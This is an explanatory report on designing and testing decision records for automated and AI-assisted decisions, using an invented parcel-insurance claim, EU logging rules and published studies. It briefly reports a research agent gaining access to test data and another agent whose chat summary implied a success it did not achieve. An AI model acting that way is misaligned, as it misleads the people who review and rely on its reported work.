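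In an invented example, a customer insures a ceramic lamp worth €180 and sends it by parcel. It arrives broken, and she claims €180, attaching three photographs the recipient took of the open box. Her policy doesn't cover fragile goods with less than 5 centimetres of padding. An image model estimates the padding at 3 centimetres, the insurer's software proposes a refusal, and a claims handler confirms it.

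### Four uses and ten questions

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes derives the contents of a record from its uses. He calls a record *sufficient* if its account of the decision is true and if someone working from it and its cited material alone can:

- *explain* why the decision had this outcome;
- *bound* the outcome, which means telling what people may rely on it for;
- *re-derive* the decision, or see exactly why nobody can;
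- *challenge* it.

Ten questions follow from these uses.

| Question | Needed to |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
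| What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four |
| What does the outcome not establish? | Bound |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| Can someone re-derive it, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive |
| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

Brandes justifies each question with a removal test. He imagines a record that answers the other nine and asks which use becomes impossible. For example, if the record did not state what the parcel refusal does not establish, a fraud investigator might read "refused" as a finding that the customer lied. The investigator could still explain, re-derive and challenge the refusal, but could not determine its limits.

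The test gives a reason to include each question but, as Brandes acknowledges, doesn't prove that ten are enough. He also wrote the questions with his earlier record format in mind, which helps explain why they match its sections. None directly asks which alternatives the decision-maker rejected, which a reviewer needs to know when an optimiser has chosen a supply plan.

### A record for the parcel claim

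The insurer's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Claim 20418; decided 8 May, 10:42; record created 10:42 | Software |
| Claim | Sender asks for €180 for a lamp broken in transit | Customer's form, 6 May |
| Why it needed a decision | Recipient took the photographs after unpacking, so the padding may have moved | Handler |
| Evidence | Photographs P1–P3; estimate of 3 cm from image model 2.3; declared contents "ceramic lamp" | Software |
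| Decision-maker | Handler 17, on the software's proposal; may decide claims up to €500 | Software, from the login |
| Rule and its application | Policy wording 12, clause 7: no cover for fragile goods with under 5 cm of padding. Ceramic is fragile, and 3 cm is under 5 cm | Software |
| Outcome | Refused in full; applies to this parcel only, unless a review changes it | Software |
| Does not establish | That the sender gave false information, or that the carrier took proper care | Standard text for this ground |
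| Depends on | The photographs showing the padding as packed; wording 12 applying on 4 May, the day of dispatch | Handler and software |
| Re-derivation | Possible for the rule, and for the estimate while the insurer keeps model 2.3; not for the handler's view that the photographs were good enough | Software |
| Challenge | Write to the claims review team by 7 July with evidence of the original packing; handler 17 takes no part | Standard text, with the date from software |

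The handler types only two short notes. If they take her a minute and her time costs €60 an hour, they cost €1 a claim. The software fills in the rest of the record from data it already holds. It should record each input when it reads it, because a value fetched later may have changed.

The record lists the model's estimate as evidence and shows in a separate field who accepted it. Brandes recommends this separation wherever a model contributes to a decision. His software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision to discourage people from writing reasons later, although the timestamp could be false.

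Suppose the customer appeals and sends a photograph from before dispatch that shows 6 centimetres of padding. The reviewer can see that the refusal depended on the recipient's photographs showing the padding as it was originally packed. If the new photograph is genuine, the refusal is no longer justified, and the reviewer can tell this without running the model again.

### What software can and can't check

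The parcel record can fail separately on conformance, adequacy, fidelity or merits. If the challenge field is blank, the record fails the conformance check. "Contact customer service" would pass that check but is inadequate, because the customer wouldn't know what to send or by when. If the handler never looked at the photographs, the record lacks fidelity. If the model misjudged the padding, the decision is wrong on its merits, but the record can still be sufficient, because sufficiency requires only adequacy and fidelity.

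Brandes tested how well software can detect defects in decision records. The usual check, schema validation, compares a record's structure with a formal template. He added three of his own: that the record has the fields its subject area requires, that 19 fields answering the ten questions are filled in, and that the record's parts are consistent. A record fails the last check if, for example, a rule relies on evidence the record doesn't list. He wrote three invented records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an advertising image and a change to a clinical-trial registry. From these he made 164 variants with one defect each.

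| Defect | Variants | Caught by schema validation | Caught by all four checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required section deleted | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Answer left empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Field required in that subject area deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Parts of the record disagree | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Schema validation missed 113 variants. This count doesn't show how well it would perform on real records, because Brandes designed the schema, the checks and the defects, and chose how many defects of each kind to make.

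The bad records that passed are better evidence. A record with all 19 answers blank passed schema validation. The five example records that Brandes published with his format passed all four checks, even though the records for a disputed label and a software approval listed the same generic way to challenge the decision.

He then falsified the record about the label, changing a split vote to a unanimous one, and the false record also passed every check. Someone could detect this only by comparing the record with another source, such as the labelling platform's log. In another variant, the record was true but the decision was wrong. The rule applied only to changes made after a trial had started, and the system had never compared the two dates. No check caught this, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the dates in the record.

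An organisation should therefore run the automatic checks on every record, have people read a sample, and compare part of that sample with logs that the decision-maker did not write.

### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a record of individual content moderation decisions. When a hosting service restricts a user's content or account, Article 17 requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in mid-November 2026.

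Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with his ten questions. The fields fully answer four: what material the platform considered, who decided, which rule applied and what restriction resulted. They partly answer two more. They identify the content but don't separately record what someone alleged about it, and the only limit a platform can state is that content breaching its terms is not illegal. The format has no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it.

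Brandes examined only the public version of the statement, which doesn't explain how to challenge a decision. The Act requires this information in the version sent to the user, so its absence from the public one doesn't mean that platforms break the law.

He also read the 25 real statements mentioned earlier, each from a different platform. All of them identified the platform and the restriction. Although the format has a field for why the content broke the rule, only 7 stated what feature or behaviour the decision rested on. Under a stricter reading that required a fact about the particular item, only one did, explaining that a browser extension had asked for two named permissions it did not use. The free text rarely made up for the missing fields, though one statement called the user "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which suggests the matter was unsettled, and another told a host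 that updating registration details would lift the restriction.

The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and 23 of the statements came from one day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the coding. He adopted the stricter reading after the first 13 statements had been read, although he reports both results. He had expected most statements to explain why the rule applied, so the result did not simply confirm his view. The main claim, that a sufficient record helps readers explain, bound, re-derive and challenge decisions better, remains untested.

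### Choosing what to store

A code such as "P7: inadequate packaging" lets a manager count refusals and lets software check that the ground exists, but the customer can't learn from it what was wrong with her parcel. The insurer can therefore require both a code and one sentence containing a fact about the case, such as "padding of 3 cm in photograph P2". Software can also compare these sentences across records. If 400 refusals in a month contain the same sentence, handlers are probably pasting it in.

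A record can contain a copy of an input, called a snapshot, or a pointer to where the input is stored. If each record involves three 4-megabyte photographs, copying them into 200,000 records a year would take 2.4 terabytes. Pointers avoid that duplication, but they work only if nobody can change the stored photographs and the insurer keeps them as long as the record. Including a hash of each photograph in the record lets a reviewer confirm that the stored file is the one the model used. The customer's address should be a snapshot, because staff may correct it later. For the policy, the record can point to a fixed version, such as wording 12, but not to "current wording".

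An organisation must also decide which decisions need a full record. *Documentation*, guidance from the UK data-protection regulator (the ICO), recommends matching the detail to the risk, so a system that suggests groceries needs less than one used in recruitment. The insurer could keep full records for refusals, reduced payments and cases where a handler overruled the software. Claims paid in full could have shorter records, but these should still include the inputs and versions, which staff may be unable to recover later. Keeping full records for a random 2% of those claims would show whether the insurer is missing cases that auditors later question. The insurer shouldn't use the model's confidence alone to choose which cases get full records, because confident mistakes would then leave the least evidence.

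Fuller records also put more personal information at risk. Cobbe and colleagues warn that someone could wrongly disclose them, or that they could be of interest to police or surveillance programmes. They suggest keeping information only if it is relevant to a likely review, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its readers. For example, the recipient's photographs might show her home, so the insurer could crop them to the box and keep the originals, with tighter access controls, until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

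Different readers can also receive different versions of the record, as they do under the Digital Services Act. But designers should decide field by field what to remove. A general address for appeals, for example, identifies nobody, so privacy is no reason to leave it out of a public record.

### Retention, access and protection against alteration

The retention period should last as long as somebody can question the decision. If the parcel customer could sue for three years, the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be too short. The insurer needs to keep the photographs and the policy wording for as long as the record that cites them. If it promises that someone can repeat the estimate, it also needs to keep the model for that long.

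Access depends on each reader's job. The customer needs the rule, the evidence and how to challenge the decision, while an engineer checking the model needs the photographs but not the customer's name. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act into design questions, including which people and systems may read, query or export the logs and how much logging will slow the system down. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording each access to these records. The ICO says that staff who explain decisions must be able to find what they need, including how each model version changed, so that they can tell a customer why a later version might give a different answer.

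Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) proposes protecting records against alteration by signing every action with a key that the agent doesn't hold. Each signature includes the previous one, as in ClinGuard's chain of hashes, and the system stores the signed receipts where the agent can't reach them. The article's author is developing a tool that does this. The article goes too far in concluding that any design based on these principles achieves what Article 12 of the AI Act intends, because Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-proofing and a correctly signed log may still omit facts a reviewer needs.

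Signatures still help protect records from later tampering. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which Brandes cites, one account described staff changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. Signed entries could expose such changes if the people making them didn't control the signing key, but they couldn't expose an entry that was already false when it was signed. Staff should correct an honest mistake by adding a dated entry and leaving the original in place.

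### Other kinds of record

The parcel record doesn't show why the insurer chose an image model or how often the model misjudges padding. Cobbe and colleagues' *reviewability* framework covers such matters by dividing the whole process into four stages:

| Stage | Steps | What the parcel insurer might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The reason for automating claims, and the contract that lets it demand information from the supplier |
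| Model building | Data collection, preparation, training, testing | The source of the training photographs, and error rates for different kinds of box |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Handlers' training, what they do in practice, and what happens after a refusal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Audit findings, and what it released to whom |

This framework suits managers who are buying or building a system, and reviewers who want to know whether it is faulty or who is responsible. It deliberately leaves the format of the records open, so it can be used alongside a decision record, which can cite the documents from each stage. Software teams often record a single design choice, such as how the software turns the model's estimate into a proposed refusal, in an *architecture decision record*, a short note of the context, the choice, its status and its consequences.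 When teams replace a note, they keep the old one.

A *provenance graph* shows where each item came from. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommended in 2013, links items to the activities that used or produced them and to the people, organisations or software responsible. The insurer's graph could connect photograph P2 to a cropped copy, the copy to model 2.3, and the model to the estimate of 3 centimetres. If the insurer later found that the cropping software cut off part of the box, it could follow the links to every affected claim. But the graph alone wouldn't show why an estimate of 3 centimetres justified a refusal. Brandes therefore treats provenance as something a decision record should cite.

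TRACE (Chang and Chang, 2026), a format for the reasoning of AI agents, requires a record before an agent makes any lasting change, such as saving a memory or clearing a plan. Each record contains a claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the objections, any missing evidence and a verdict. The program that acts on the record must not proceed if the record is incomplete. The program may set a stricter standard than the verdict and must add its own decision to the record.

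In Chang and Chang's invented example, a model predicts with high confidence that a flood-rescue plan will succeed, although its own scores show that the situation is unlike its training data. The verdict is to defer, so the planning software holds the plan, and a drone observation leads to a different route. This approach suits agents whose mistakes would carry over into later work, but Chang and Chang have not yet tested it in operation. A language model may fill in the fields, so a reviewer can't assume that the reasons in the record produced the action. Brandes points out that the format has no fields for how long an outcome holds or how someone can challenge it.

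The *decision bill of materials* is meant for disputes where someone may doubt that the model or the record is genuine. In *A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions*, Wenzel, Alam and colleagues (2025) create one document for the model's training and another for each decision, linked by a hash. The training document lists the data, settings, test results and software versions. The decision document lists the inputs, output, threshold and time. Software creates and signs both inside a protected part of the processor, so that even someone who controls the rest of the computer can't alter them without being detected.

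They built the system for an app that judges whether mushrooms are poisonous. In a preliminary test on tables of mushroom features, protected training took 157 times as long as running the same program in an ordinary software container, and 325 times as long as running it directly on the machine. Starting up and loading software and data took almost 99% of the protected run's time, so the slowdown would probably be smaller for longer training. They did not run the speed test on image training because they lacked suitable protected graphics processors.

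The signatures don't make the training data correct. If an attacker mislabels poisonous mushrooms before training, the document preserves evidence of which data the developers used but doesn't detect the attack. Its listed fields also don't cover who approved the threshold or how to challenge a result. For most parcel claims, ordinary signed records would be enough.

### Logging standards

The AI Act's logging duties leave most of these choices open. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies the purposes of the logs but not their format or required fields. It lists minimum contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* suggests that Solozobov's Decision Event Schema could guide what rule-based and hybrid systems log, but notes that no single log captures a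 decision spread across several agents.

Standards bodies are working on two documents that cover logging in AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, contains requirements for logging events. The European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects logging to the AI Act. According to VDE, a German technology association, the draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, how to monitor a system in use and what the instructions should contain.

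*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the German version as still planned.

When the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard, the standard becomes a *harmonised standard*, and authorities presume that a provider following it meets the corresponding duty. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management, so organisations can't yet rely on one for logging.

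The Act has a particular gap around AI agents. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that the words "agent" and "reasoning" do not appear in the Act's documentation and record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. The Act treats a model and the tools it calls as one system, but an authority can demand only the logs that the provider controls. A security standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, is more specific. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the standard requires logs of security-critical actions to include who approved them, when, with what settings and with what result.

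Even a log that meets a future standard may not contain enough information for a review. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to record events without showing that effective human oversight was possible. An entry reading "approved, 10:42" doesn't show what the approver saw or whether they had authority to refuse. A designer can apply the logging standards to the event log and have the decision record cite the relevant entries.

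## Testing whether records reduce the work

A structured record could help a reviewer answer more of her questions, finish sooner or reach a better conclusion. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if the parcel insurer's software had copied another parcel's padding estimate into the record, a reviewer could answer every question from that record, finish in five minutes and still uphold a refusal that the photographs contradict.

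Most of the evidence concerns how many questions a record can answer, probably because researchers can test that without recruiting any reviewers.

### Whether records answer more questions

The comparison in *Brain API*, mentioned earlier, used ten decisions about whether software could run under a set of published security policies. It scored a structured record and a conventional log on six questions:

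| Question | Structured record | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system allow the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The system's author, who also set the questions, lists seven things a record should contain. His prototype fully recorded only three of them: the options considered, the options rejected and the rationale. It stored a reference number in place of the user's request and left out the conditions at the time, such as a cost limit. An auditor who asked what preferences the user had stated would have found no answer.

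Re-deriving all ten decisions was also an easy test. Each decision seems to have had one option that complied with the policy and one that didn't, so anyone who picked the compliant option would have been right without using the ranking. No auditor tried to use the records, and the paper leaves that for later work.

*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-month project on simulated loans by King's College London, the University of Southampton and the ICO. In two workshops with ICO experts, the researchers collected questions people might ask about a loan decision and sorted them into 13 categories, such as where the lender got its data and how it chose its threshold. They then used the questions to work out what to record.

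Their software refused an application if the estimated chance of non-repayment was above 50%, approved it below 20%, and sent the rest to a loan officer, whose decisions were also simulated. The software recorded each step in a provenance graph. To answer a question, it searched the graph for the relevant entries and put them into a prepared sentence. For example, an applicant who asked whether the decision was fully automated could learn which officer had reviewed it and which data the officer had used.

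The software could answer questions in eight categories. It did not cover three categories on fairness and bias because experts disagree about how to define them. Answers in the remaining two, on how the lender chose its threshold and how often it rechecked the model, depended on human work outside the software. In one published example, the model recommended approval and the officer refused the loan. The graph identifies the officer, the review policy and the data, but not the reason for the disagreement.

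This is better evidence than the Brain API score because experts from a regulator helped choose the questions. But Huynh and colleagues did not test whether applicants understood the answers or whether the answers saved reviewers work.

### Whether reviewers finish faster

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how long people take to review an automated decision with and without a decision record. The claim that records save time therefore rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

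Some of that evidence comes from research agents, which search papers, form hypotheses and run experiments for an hour or more without supervision. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers to review two completed runs each, one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer, and the other in Atlas. Atlas adds a tree of the agent's decisions, including the options it postponed or ruled out. It can also arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments from a run as a table, timeline or graph. The average run took 84 minutes and contained 170 such items.

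Participants used each tool for six tasks, such as finding a decision they would have made differently and choosing what to do next. They rated how clearly they could see the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Thirteen of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas, and the median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale.

Participants had the same 20-minute limit with either tool, so the study couldn't show whether Atlas saved time. The limit was also short, since researchers the team had interviewed beforehand typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of a run.

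Atlas also tested the effect of arranging information differently, not the effect of having a record at all. The ordinary log contained the same postponed and rejected options, but participants struggled to find them. An organisation with complete logs may therefore be able to help reviewers by displaying those logs better, before it asks staff to record anything new. Brandes cites an earlier user study in which the structure of a disclosure also affected whether it achieved its purpose.

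Other researchers have prepared tools or tests but have no timings. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) describes a test of accuracy and completion time on 12 audit tasks, but nobody has yet recruited participants for it. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a "decision receipt" that separately lists what an AI agent did, what it inferred and what the customer confirmed. According to the paper, nobody has measured whether its viewer for these receipts is easy to use or affects analysts' decisions.

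### Whether reviews reach better conclusions

There is slightly more evidence about finding errors, though it comes from a small experiment on scientific research. DiscoveryAgent uses AI agents to carry out research projects and saves every query, result and version of the code. A separate AI, the audit agent, can search these records and answer questions about them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the research and asked people to look for problems. Some people had the full record and an audit agent, while others had only the final report and the code.

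People with the audit agent reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. People with only the report and code reported 21, of which one matched. According to the paper's summary, scientists found 14 times as many valid errors with the audit agent, but the share of reported problems that matched planted errors was only about nine times as high (42% against 5%). Both ratios depend heavily on that single match. If people without the agent had found one more planted error, the ratios would have fallen to 7 and about 4.5. Each group also seems to have had only about four people.

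The experiment can't separate the effect of the record from that of the AI assistant. People with the record alone might have been overwhelmed by it, or an assistant might have found the errors from the code alone. Testing the record would require a group that had it but no assistant.

Records have also exposed errors that nobody planted. Queen and colleagues' audit agents found that a research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team could then identify the round when this happened, return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work. In another case, six people used Atlas for about a week. One of them understood from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but then saw in the decision tree that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset. These cases show that records can correct a mistaken conclusion, but they don't show how often this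 happens.

### Form-filling, surveillance and false confidence

Keeping records can also change how staff work. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful, for example when recording customers' details. But 23 said staff had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

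The earlier account of staff making temporary bulk edits before an audit to meet performance targets comes from this survey. Brandes writes as if respondents had also described colleagues changing the timing of records, categorising events favourably and falsifying entries. The survey paper lists these as things staff *may* do and doesn't say how many respondents had seen them. Planning for falsified records is reasonable, but the survey doesn't show how common they are.

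Complaints about form-filling are fair. In the survey, 47% of organisations still kept some records by hand. If typing a record took one minute per decision, an office that makes 200,000 decisions a year would spend about 3,300 hours typing, and hurried staff may enter anything that lets them move to the next screen. If software filled in most fields, as in the parcel record, staff would only have to explain what the software can't record, such as why they overruled a score.

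Concerns about surveillance are harder to answer. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". The same data are often useful for both reviewing decisions and monitoring staff. A log showing that a benefits officer confirmed a suspension in 42 seconds may help a claimant argue that nobody considered her case, but a manager could also use it to rank officers by speed. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of these records for monitoring workers. For instance, an office could release an officer's timings only to the reviewer of a disputed case. The officer would still have to answer for a careless decision, but she would have less reason to leave files open just to look thorough.

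A tidy record may also lead a reviewer to stop looking too soon. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes AI agents that used checklists from papers' authors to check whether they could reproduce the published results. The checklists helped the agents interpret what they found, but could also lead them to overlook problems. In one comparison, all three agents with a complete checklist cited an estimate from it and skipped a full run because the run would have exceeded their 30-minute limit.

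People may react differently, and unstructured logs can also mislead a reviewer. A structured record at least contains specific claims that the reviewer can compare with another source. Automatic checks won't do this for her, since Brandes's deliberately falsified record passed all of his automatic checks. An organisation can test whether its reviewers make this comparison.

### A trial an organisation could run

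The organisation would first keep records for every decision of one type for several months, then select closed cases from that period. It shouldn't write records afterwards for older cases, because the writer would already know what the dispute was about. It can then run the trial as follows:

1. Write a yes-or-no question for each case, and have two experienced people agree on the answer from all the available evidence. Include some cases in which the evidence leaves the question undecided, as *OntoKG-EQ* proposes.
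2. Assign each case at random to a reviewer who has not seen it, and decide at random whether she gets the record. Each reviewer should handle some cases with records and some without.
3. Give everyone the same access to logs, backups and colleagues. Withhold the evidence that the original reviewer collected, because finding it is much of the work a record might save.
4. Measure working time from the question to the written answer, including the time of colleagues who help. Keep unfinished reviews in the results.
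5. Have someone who doesn't know which reviewers had records mark the answers.
6. Add some cases with false records, and analyse them separately.

To make a false record, the organisers change one important fact in a copy of a record, such as a claimant's savings, and leave the logs unchanged. They should also give the same cases to reviewers without records. If those reviewers reach the right answer more often than the reviewers given false records, the false records did harm.

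Reviewers should know that some records may be false, but not which ones. The warning will probably make them check more carefully than usual, so the trial may overstate how many false records they would catch in ordinary work and understate the time that records save. The problem is worse if participants know that every case contains a fault, as in the protocol for auditing AI-written research in *AutoResearch* (2026). Most records in the trial should therefore be true.

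The number of reviews needed depends on how much review times vary:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here n is the number of reviews in each group, s is the standard deviation of review times, and d is the saving the trial should be able to detect. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a saving of size d. If the standard deviation is 4 hours, the numbers are:

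| Saving to detect | Reviews in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 251 |
| 2 hours | 63 |
| 3 hours | 28 |
| 4 hours | 16 |

If reviews take six hours without records and four with them, the 126 reviews needed to detect a two-hour saving would take 630 hours. At €60 an hour, they would cost €37,800, not counting the false records or the preparation.

A few very long reviews can greatly increase the number of reviews a trial needs. In the earlier example of 20 reviews, two of which took 42 hours each, the standard deviation is 12 hours. Detecting a two-hour saving would then take about 565 reviews in each group. The organisation can reduce the number needed by giving each case to two reviewers, one with the record and one without, and comparing their times. With a standard deviation of 4 hours and a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' times, 32 cases would be enough. That is 64 reviews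 in total, compared with 126 without pairing.

Records can save time without saving enough to pay for themselves. The hypothetical office in the cost estimate needed to save three hours per review to break even. With 63 reviews in each group, the trial would measure the saving to within about 1.4 hours. If it measured a saving of four hours, the true saving could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.4 hours, and the office still wouldn't know whether it had broken even.

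Measuring accuracy takes more cases than measuring time. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% correct answers would require about 200 reviews in each group. A test with 20 false records can reveal only a serious problem. If reviewers caught 10 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Before the trial, the organisation should decide what it will do if records make reviewers faster but less accurate. It could require reviewers to check the most important entry against an independent log, then repeat the trial to see how much time the records still save.
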